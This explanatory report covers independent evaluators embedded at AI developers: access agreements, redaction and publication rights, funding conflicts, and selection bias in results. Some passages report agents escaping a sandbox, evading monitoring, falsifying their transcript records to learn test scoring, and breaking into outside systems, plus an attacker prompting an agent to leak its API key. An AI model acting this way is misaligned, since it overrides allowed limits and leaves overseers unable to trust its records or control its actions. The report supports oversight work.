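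All four developers answered METR's detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities, how they used the models internally and how they monitored agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the answers contained information that the developers' public documents did not. METR also found that the developers differed in how thoroughly they tracked their own use of computing power, which matters because a hidden group of agents needs computing power to keep running. METR could publish without the developers' approval, although its text does not mark every place where it left out supporting context.

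A common questionnaire lets an evaluator compare developers, but the evaluator has to trust their answers unless it can check them. By May, METR had worked inside only one of the four companies, Anthropic, so it had less to check the other three companies' answers against. METR also used the word "plausibly" in its conclusion, which leaves the probability open. The break-in at Hugging Face two months later made the warning less speculative, because agents there escaped their sandbox and evaded monitoring. But they did so during a test that OpenAI had started, so this was not a deployment that nobody knew about.

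### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and have access to its internal records, staff and systems at the same time. METR took part in three of these assessments in 2026, two of them with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

| Exercise | Evaluators | Time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
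| Anthropic, March | One METR employee | Three weeks | Part of the monitoring and security systems for internal agents |
| OpenAI, July and August | METR and Redwood Research | Six days on site | Behaviour of the agents in the Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI, published in October | One METR and one Redwood employee | Three weeks | The system that monitors internal agents for misalignment |

The evaluators found previously unknown weaknesses in both companies' monitoring systems. METR called one problem at Anthropic "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, which supports the case for letting evaluators test live systems. Anthropic fixed another in less than 24 hours. However, Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public account describes no formal procedure for cases where Anthropic declined to fix a problem. The account also mentions no test of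 what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, including whether a person reviews it in time to prevent harm.

At OpenAI, METR and Redwood investigated what the agents had done during the incident and why, and they depended on records that OpenAI supplied. They had planned two days on site, but OpenAI agreed to further visits so that they could clear up questions about the data and address limitations in earlier drafts of their report. They also asked for a fuller set of transcripts. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries on a message board that the agents had used. They had to delegate much of this reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 in API credits.

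OpenAI did not let METR and Redwood query the model involved or give them direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and it could redact non-public information from their report. The evaluators estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the agents' activity, because some environments had been reset and some runs had ended early. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques that made the record differ from what they had done. From this partial record, the evaluators could still identify a main motive, which was to understand how the test would be scored, but they could not rerun the model to check their explanation.

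In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host an outside review team with ongoing access. The team would have desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, and roughly the same tools, permissions and access to employees as the company's internal risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues describe only Amodei's promise as a commitment to an ongoing arrangement. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing to anything specific.

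By October, Anthropic had begun to carry out its promise with the team of six from METR, a large increase from one employee for three weeks. OpenAI had signed its agreements with four organisations, but the best evidence of access in use there is the fixed three-week exercise on its monitoring system. METR published its report on that exercise on 22 October.

A standing team could also investigate incidents sooner. Anthropic disclosed in July that models in its cybersecurity tests had reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and broken into the systems of three organisations. It had not noticed the incidents at first. Investigators of such cases may need transcripts, intermediate versions of the model, the environment it ran in and a lot of computing power. If evaluators already work at the company, they know its systems, and much of the legal and technical preparation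 is done.

### How long and how often

A visit of fixed length is the easiest to arrange, because both sides know how many people they need and for how long. But the evaluators have to choose that length before they understand the systems, and they may run out of time just as they find something unexpected. The work at OpenAI took three times as long as planned and continued only because OpenAI consented. One remedy is to end a visit when the evaluators have completed an agreed set of tests, perhaps with a maximum length.

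A single visit also provides little evidence about the months that follow. The March exercise at Anthropic was a one-off, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. If the developer decides each time whether to invite evaluators, it may choose times when it expects a favourable result.

Periodic visits remove most of that choice and let evaluators check whether the developer has fixed earlier problems. But evaluators who spend three weeks of every 13-week quarter at a company are present for only 23% of the year, and a change the developer makes just after they leave goes unexamined for ten weeks. A developer that knows the dates can also prepare for the visits. Nuclear and food inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason, but an AI developer may need time to vet visitors and arrange secure access.

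Event-triggered reviews take place when something important has changed. The developer and evaluators could agree in advance on triggers, such as a large gain in capability, new permissions for agents or a serious incident. This makes good use of scarce evaluators. However, many triggers are visible only inside the company, so evaluators rely on the developer to report them. A review triggered by an incident also starts after the harm has occurred.

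Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators maintain a continuous presence, carry out targeted investigations after incidents or major changes, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They reason that internal models, permissions and monitoring change too quickly for the findings of a visit to last. The US nuclear regulator already stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and a US banking regulator keeps staff on site at banks with assets of more than $500 billion. These examples show that a permanent presence is workable, but the inspectors work for the state and have legal powers, so evaluators invited by a company may be less effective.

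A continuous presence also ties up staff that few organisations can spare, and evaluators who share an office with a developer for months may become reluctant to criticise it. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators or having coworkers based elsewhere check their findings. Rotation weakens one of the main benefits of a continuous presence, because new evaluators have to learn the developer's systems from scratch.

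Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a different division of work, with periodic deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and event-triggered reviews for new releases and serious incidents. Continuous automated monitoring would cover things that change quickly, such as a model's behaviour through its API. Every finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they no longer apply. This approach would need fewer resident evaluators, but it works only where a machine can detect the relevant change. For example, evaluators might not learn until the next deep review that a monitoring team has stopped reading its alerts.

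### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit justifies. An AAL indicates how far the auditors had to take the developer's word and how much of the company they examined, whereas the access levels AL1 to AL3 describe what an evaluator receives.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regarded this as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, and recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI in general. AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the organisation. At AAL-3, auditors would take still less for granted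 and examine more of the company's systems and processes. At AAL-4, they could rule out any deception by the company that would affect the result. Brundage and colleagues consider neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 technically or organisationally feasible yet.

The scale predates the embedded assessments, and Brundage and colleagues have not rated them. METR's document reviews seem closest to AAL-1, since METR worked from drafts, summaries and answers that Anthropic provided, though the reviews also covered some of the company's practices. The tests of live monitoring systems relied less on the developers' statements, as AAL-2 requires, but each covered only a small part of a company. Anthropic's standing arrangement with METR could come closer to AAL-2 if METR can examine more than monitoring. AAL-4 is much further away. In its investigation at OpenAI, METR could ask for more transcripts but had no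 independent way to establish that it had received all of them.

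## Confidentiality, redaction and the right to publish

Evaluators who have seen a developer's records may not be free to disclose their contents. The two sides settle this in an access agreement, normally before work begins. Each clause protects a reasonable interest, but most can also change what the public reads.

### Scope, secrets and people

The scope clause lists the systems, documents and staff that evaluators may examine. It stops a developer from withdrawing access once the findings become uncomfortable, and the developer knows from it what it will have to secure. Nobody can predict every document that will matter, so Charnock and colleagues also want a procedure for requesting more. The developer would grant each request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to give the evaluators.

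An evaluation with a narrow scope can mislead even when its report is accurate. Evaluators may truthfully report that they found nothing wrong in the part they examined, and readers may take this as a verdict on the whole company. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's planned alignment assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment, but will instead look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success.

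Confidentiality rules, such as non-disclosure agreements and limits on copies, mainly protect the developer. They could also cover who stores, reviews and deletes the evaluators' notes. A developer that controls the notes can see which suspicions the evaluators are pursuing, and evaluators without their notes will struggle to defend a disputed finding.

Secrecy also limits criticism from the evaluators' own colleagues. After the exercise on Anthropic's monitoring systems in March 2026, METR (2026) gave Anthropic the full 26-page report, but only some METR staff received a copy, which was redacted. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the work of the team now embedded there. This makes it harder for colleagues outside the team to check its findings, and such checks are one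 safeguard against evaluators growing too close to the developer.

Developers may also vet individual evaluators to keep out thieves and spies. Vetting takes time, and a developer that can reject evaluators without explanation could exclude its best-informed critics.

Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI worried about embedded evaluators taking proprietary information to competitors. One measure under discussion would have barred anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make companies harder to compare, because few people have the skills to assess even one of them.

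A cooling-off period bars evaluators from taking a job with the developer they assessed, or with a competitor, for some time afterwards. This also protects the public, since an evaluator who hopes to be hired has a reason to be lenient. US rules impose such periods on nuclear inspectors, bank examiners and financial auditors, though Charnock and colleagues warn that they could make recruitment harder.

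Anthropic deals with the risk from rivals partly by not routinely showing METR's embedded team the architecture of its models, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Architecture can matter to safety, for example if a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read. The evaluators would then need to know enough to ask for the details.

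### How METR keeps secrets, and two near-misses

METR's confidentiality policy covers conversations as well as files. According to METR (2026), only the researchers working on an evaluation can generate or read the model's outputs, and they keep their code in a separate copy that colleagues cannot see. They refer to the model by its codename and to its developer as, for example, the "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the room knows which company they mean. New employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews.

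The policy also warns of less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry on a meeting-room display or a forecast on a public prediction market. METR staff can also reveal which models they have access to by confirming that they have no access to others.

These precautions limit what METR's staff can contribute to public debate. Staff have to base any comment about a developer on public information. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but outside official communications they should not say that no company has a model close to performing a certain task. As a result, the people who know most about unreleased models often cannot correct public misconceptions about them.

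METR has also had problems with its own security. In March 2026, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The server's web application, which the researcher had built with AI, had a flaw that silently disabled the login check. METR (2026) reports that an attacker found the server and prompted an agent to reveal its API key. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of free credits that a developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations routinely use huge amounts of computing and produce odd error messages. It also received no bill that could have alerted it, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

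The second incident came closer to developer data. In May, attackers apparently looking for money, and perhaps for access to advanced models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. At about the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished evaluation data accessible. METR had meant the exposed database to hold only data from public models but had accidentally included some sensitive outputs. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had interacted with the faulty system in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data.

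METR's security consultant confirmed its findings about the March theft. METR has since appointed a head of security, separated its public applications from its internal systems and set spending alerts on its keys where possible. The May incident supports developers' concerns more than the March one, because anyone who found the bug could have accessed the sensitive outputs, and METR was lucky that an honest outsider found it. It also strengthens the case for on-site work, since transcripts that never leave the developer's systems cannot end up in an evaluator's database by mistake.

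### Checking, redacting and approving a report

Before an evaluator publishes, the developer usually reads a draft and points out factual errors. This protects the company from false claims and helps readers, as when Anthropic's explanations led METR to withdraw criticisms that were wrong. But developers can also comment on emphasis and tone, where there is no objective way to settle a disagreement. Several AI companies received even METR's account of its own security incidents before publication, and METR made minor wording changes in response.

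An evaluator can make a developer's influence on a review visible by publishing both the original and the updated version. METR (2026) did this with its review of Anthropic's section on automated research. It explained the differences in an appendix and recommended that readers use the original.

A redaction clause lets the developer remove certain information. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed limiting redactions to material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. Under his proposal, a company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The commercial category is the widest of the four, since almost any detail about how a company trains its models could help a competitor.

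Evaluators often state whether redactions mattered. METR (2025) judged that the redactions in Anthropic's first sabotage report were justified on balance and accurately marked. Sato, a METR author, listed what METR had removed from its evaluation of GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He wrote that none of this had affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has a similar statement covering all four participating companies.

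Such statements are useful, but readers must trust the evaluator's judgement of what was important. A redaction can leave a conclusion intact but remove the evidence that might have led a reader to reject it. This matters more when experts disagree about how to interpret the evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control over AI is too immature for outsiders to "verify" safety the way an auditor verifies accounts. Companies do not make standardised claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk. If she is right, a report that gives only a trusted evaluator's verdict will do little to help others develop standards.

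An approval clause gives the developer the most power, because the evaluator cannot publish anything the clause covers without the developer's consent. The clause may cover the whole report or only the confidential information in it. The narrower version can still block a finding that depends on private records, as METR acknowledged of its agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Four publication regimes and the effect of a veto

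Charnock and colleagues distinguish four degrees of public disclosure. They assume that the developer itself receives the full findings in each case.

| What is public | What readers can learn | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that a review took place | Everything |
| Notice | Which developer, for what purpose and when | All findings |
| Summary | Scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Most of the supporting evidence |
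| Detailed report | Methods, specific findings, evidence and open questions as well | Redacted material |

Publishing nothing exposes the developer to the least risk, so a reluctant company might be more willing to let evaluators in. The company can still fix what they find, but it faces no public pressure to do so. Publishing only a notice that the review took place at least prevents secret reviews. However, the notice can reassure people without good reason, because companies that passed and companies that failed could both announce an independent review.

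A summary takes less work to prepare and clear than a detailed report. METR's public account of its March exercise at Anthropic was a summary. It said that none of the weaknesses METR had found severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report, but readers could not check this without knowing what the weaknesses were. A detailed report would let readers try to check, and other developers could learn from it to look for the same faults, but attackers might learn from it too. The evaluator and the developer can also disagree about what belongs in a summary. For example, a near-miss is easy to leave out, even if it revealed a serious weakness.

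An agreement can combine these regimes. Under an "exit clause", the evaluator plans to publish its findings, but the developer may block them and allow only a notice. Charnock and colleagues think this could encourage more companies to take part, but would also let them suppress bad news.

Suppose evaluators complete ten reviews, six favourable and four unfavourable, and the developers block all four unfavourable ones. Without notices of the blocked reviews, the public sees six favourable results out of six, although the true favourable rate is 60%. If the developers block only two of the four, the public sees six out of eight, or 75%. In both cases the public record overstates the share of favourable results, even if every published report is accurate.

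Notices partly correct this error. Readers would then know of ten reviews and see findings from six, so they could conclude that up to four had gone badly. A developer might instead have blocked a favourable report to protect a trade secret. But developers would have a reason to publish good results, since readers would suspect that unpublished results were bad.

A veto can also change findings without being used. Evaluators who expect a developer to block an unfavourable report may soften it until the developer accepts it. If four of ten reports are unfavourable, and evaluators soften two while developers block the other two, the public sees eight reviews with no clear failure and only two gaps. So the fact that a developer has never vetoed a report is weak evidence that its veto has had no effect.

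### The talks of October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators freedom to publish. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. One of the sources said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October. Besides the limits on working for rivals, the talks covered having the companies' employees observe embedded teams at work. This would help prevent leaks, but staff might speak less openly to an evaluator with a colleague watching.

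Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

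Neither reply fully contradicts the report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI did not say how much it would treat as confidential. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, a common term in the technology industry. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

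On 15 October Anthropic announced clearer terms. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it gives evaluators deep access to information it cannot publish and expects them to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. It is developing three tiers, which Reuters describes as follows:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
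- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can publicly challenge the redactions.
- The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR is in this tier.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly that a redaction went too far, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope, the access and other limitations. A day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication.

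These publication rights are stronger than those METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not every evaluator at Anthropic has them. The tiers also give new evaluators a reason to be cautious, because a first-tier evaluator needs Anthropic to approve both its report and its promotion to a higher tier. Anthropic has said, for example, that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication once the current review is finished.

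OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will have a team of six at the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

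Under a further condition, Apollo may publish what employees tell its evaluators only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistakes. But if the only evidence of a problem is what several engineers said, OpenAI can keep the details out of the report by declining to attest. Apollo could still disclose that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

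Publication rights differ among the other three. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it also plans to publish what it learns. METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run.

According to thezvi, the assessors have no access to OpenAI's Slack channels and can speak only to certain staff. He concludes that the terms fall well short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says it intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027.

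### What OpenAI could remove from the Hugging Face report

The rules for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had restricted the developer less. METR and Redwood Research could publish an agreed description of their assignment and its terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, as Charnock and colleagues note. Nearly everything the investigators had learned from the transcripts was non-public, so the terms would have allowed OpenAI to remove most of their findings.

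Some information was redacted from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments. They said the report omitted nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually provided.

METR and Redwood also acknowledged a pressure that did not come from any contract clause. Reuters reports that, when drafting, editing and redacting the report, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This clearly did not silence them, since the published report still damaged OpenAI by revealing the scale of the attack. But readers cannot tell how the report would have differed without this concern.

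### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access agreements bind evaluators, while company rules limit what the developer's employees may tell them. A dispute at OpenAI showed how uncertain these limits can be. In early October 2026 three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said publicly that OpenAI had fired them the week before on pretexts. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) presents both sides.

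Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean he was accused of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing.

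In Wang's case, by contrast, OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. It said all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It called the matter a "significant breach of trust". *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi) quotes a company statement that an internal investigation had confirmed the mishandling. In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote that OpenAI strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

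It is unclear from the public evidence who is right. OpenAI has not published details of the violations, and a company may have good reasons to keep a personnel investigation private. The researchers have an interest in presenting themselves as wrongly dismissed, but they invited OpenAI to send them its specific concerns in writing. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who do not know which conversations could get them dismissed are likely to say less to evaluators, and the three researchers warned that their former colleagues were already afraid. A written list of what staff may share with evaluators would protect both the company and its employees. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by encouraging its staff to treat METR's team like colleagues who work on alignment risks.

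### Legal protection with and without a contract

Evaluators have to do things that would normally look like an attack, such as trying to break safeguards or get around monitoring. An agreement can therefore include a safe harbor for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Without one, evaluators may avoid the most revealing tests or soften their conclusions for fear of a lawsuit. The limits of a safe harbor are difficult to define because vague wording gives evaluators little protection and overly generous wording could excuse misconduct.

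Agreements can also specify what happens if a court or an authority demands the evaluators' notes. The evaluators may have to inform the developer, where the law permits, and ask for confidential treatment. This protects the developer's secrets and lets both sides know the procedure in advance. But evaluators who expect a court to read their notes may write less down, and a long notification procedure could delay a warning to the authorities. Charnock and colleagues suggest that agreements explicitly preserve whistleblowing rights.

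Researchers who test public models without a contract have signed no non-disclosure agreement with the developer and need no approval to publish. But they have no special access, and a developer may suspend their accounts or threaten to sue if their tests break its terms of service. A suspension can ruin a study by preventing the researcher from completing the planned runs.

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbor to protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and a technical one to protect their accounts. The technical safe harbor is harder to carry out, because a researcher testing whether a model will help build a weapon sends much the same prompts as someone who wants to build one. A developer would need some way to recognise researchers, such as advance registration, and whoever controls registration could use it to keep critics out.

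Protections for researchers have gone further in software security, where the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends that organisations treat research conducted under their disclosure policy as authorised and promise not to sue. Charnock and colleagues cite this as the precedent for a safe harbor for AI evaluators, which they present as an option for future agreements rather than as established practice. In September 2026, more than two years after the first proposal, over 200 researchers signed a public letter on minimum conditions for evaluators that again asked for protection from retaliation.

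## Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

The right to publish protects an evaluator's findings, but the choice of evaluator can influence those findings as much as any redaction. The party that pays an evaluator need not be the one that chooses it. In the UK, for example, the Financial Conduct Authority can require an outside expert to review a financial firm. Either the authority or the firm appoints the expert, and the firm pays in both cases (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). In AI, developers usually choose the evaluator, while the money comes from donors, governments or the developers themselves.

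### Where the money comes from

METR is the best-known evaluator that refuses developers' money. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports an early grant from the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund ambitious projects. The grant was about $38 million for a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR. In August 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million, about four times its share of the earlier grant. A small part of its income comes from the European AI Office, which it advises on assessing the risk of losing control over AI.

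METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but in an undated post its head, Barnes, described a looser rule that allowed such donations if the donors were not senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of METR's funding. She wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave the example that several developers gave it free access to models for research even when it was not evaluating anything for them.

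Independence also makes hiring harder for METR, because its fundraising, as Barnes noted, limits whom it can recruit when AI companies offer such high salaries. Nor has independence ended doubts about METR's neutrality. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have pointed to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's refusal of company money rules out direct payment, but Sacks's objection is about personal and financial connections, which are harder to rule out in such a small field.

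Other evaluators accept payment from developers. In November 2025, OpenAI promised that no payment to its assessors depends on the result, which rules out a bonus for a favourable report. An evaluator can still hope for another contract, though, and that depends on whether OpenAI wants to work with it again.

OpenAI also has considerable influence over evaluators who take no money from it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that, for many of the assessments announced in November 2026, OpenAI approves each member of the research team. The choice of subject also matters, and as thezvi points out, none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

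Evaluators can also have financial interests beyond their fees. Thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the four, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that a developer might buy has more at stake in its relationship with that developer than the fee for one assessment.

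### Anthropic's contract with Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity in this area. This is planned investment in the field, not the price of the contract. Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, almost three times METR's $71 million in commitments.

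Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models. Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients use the models that its subsidiary Faculty will evaluate. If Faculty reported a serious fault in Claude, Accenture could lose sales.

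This is the main objection to the contract. By 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. No frontier developer should own or govern the evaluators, they should have no other significant business with such companies, and no payment should depend on their findings. A fixed fee from Anthropic would meet the condition on payment. But, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* observes, the joint business group conflicts with the letter.

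*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while serving as its auditor, and overlooked signs of fraud. The danger came more from the consulting business than from the audit fee. Accenture is in a similar position because of its partnership with Anthropic, though nobody has shown that the partnership has influenced any finding.

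Anthropic is paying its evaluator directly but says this is not how funding should work, a point Stanciuc (2026) makes in the headline of *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic said it was doing so because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Until then, it plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators, including nonprofits that cover their own costs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI.

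ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic will also work with other evaluators and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. If METR and Accenture examine the same risk, readers can compare their conclusions. Accenture is also large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, while a small evaluator paid mainly by Anthropic might not survive that loss.

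These are good reasons for a temporary arrangement, but they do not remove the conflict. According to Infobae, one of Anthropic's own four conditions for outside evaluators is financial and operational independence from the company they evaluate. Accenture does not clearly meet that condition. In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic's partnerships with evaluators other than METR were still at an early stage, so there was little published work to judge Accenture by.

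### How selection biases honest results

Published results can be too favourable even if every evaluator is honest and no method favours the developer, because the developer chooses which evaluator to hire, which version of the model to submit and which result to show.

Suppose a developer commissions *n* independent safety evaluations of the same model and shows only the highest score. Each score equals the model's true score plus a normally distributed random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of scores fall within 10 points of the truth. On average, the highest score then overstates the true score by 10 times the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. This bias is about 8.5 points for three evaluations and 15.4 points for ten.

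The table gives the resulting bias and the chance that a model whose true score is 10 points below the pass mark gets at least one passing score.

| Evaluations | Average error of the best score | Chance that an unsafe model passes at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 16% |
| 2 | 5.6 points | 29% |
| 3 | 8.5 points | 40% |
| 5 | 11.6 points | 58% |
| 10 | 15.4 points | 82% |

A developer that commissions ten evaluations is more likely than not to obtain at least one pass for a model that a single evaluator would fail about five times out of six. Economists call this rating shopping. The 10-point error assumed here is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much AI evaluators' scores vary when they assess the same model. The calculation also assumes that evaluators' errors are independent, but evaluators who use the same tasks will tend to make the same mistakes. If their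 errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bias of the best of ten scores falls from 15.4 to about 10.9 points.

Some evaluators are consistently stricter than others. They may use harder tasks, spend more time looking for failures or require stronger evidence before they give a favourable result. A developer that hires the most lenient evaluator gets a favourable result every time, and having the same evaluator repeat the test won't reveal its leniency. This can happen without bad faith, because a developer may renew contracts with evaluators it finds easy to work with, and these may be the ones that raise fewer objections.

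When a developer tests ten versions of a model, some may really be better than others, so choosing the best is partly ordinary product development. Suppose that the versions' true scores and the measurement error each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best observed score will then be about 21.8 points above the average. Half of this lead is real, and the other half is luck that should disappear when the developer tests the chosen version again. A more serious problem arises if the developer submits one version for testing and releases another, because the score may then be a poor guide to the released version's performance.

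A single evaluation can produce several results. METR published three very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, each based on a different way of treating cheating. If OpenAI had been able to choose among them, it could have made the model look much less or much more capable without changing any data.

For tests of dangerous capabilities, the developer would usually prefer a low score, and the bias runs the other way by the same amount.

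### Private testing at LMArena

The best-documented case in AI is LMArena, which publicly ranks models by general quality and so provides only indirect evidence about safety evaluations. On its website, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into a score for each model, much as chess organisations rate players. Developers advertise high positions on its leaderboard.

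In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that a few developers could test many versions privately before a release and withdraw those that did badly. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

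The researchers also tried this themselves by submitting two identical copies of a model called Aya Vision 8B, which received scores of 1,052 and 1,069. The 17-point gap could only reflect chance in the votes, but it was large enough that several other models ranked between the two copies. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Developers can use such data to train their models for what the site's users prefer.

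Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which develops models that compete on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome too. LMArena disputed the main conclusion. It said that any developer could ask for private tests, that it had disclosed the practice, and that it published the score of the model a developer released rather than the highest score from testing. It also argued that users kept voting after release, so the score would move towards its true value.

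This reply is partly convincing. If a version scored well in its private tests by luck, and three quarters of the votes behind its later score are new, only about a quarter of the original bias remains. But the bias is largest on release day, when the developer advertises the score and journalists report it. New votes also cannot correct the score of a version that the developer tuned to please the site's users, because later voters share the same tastes.

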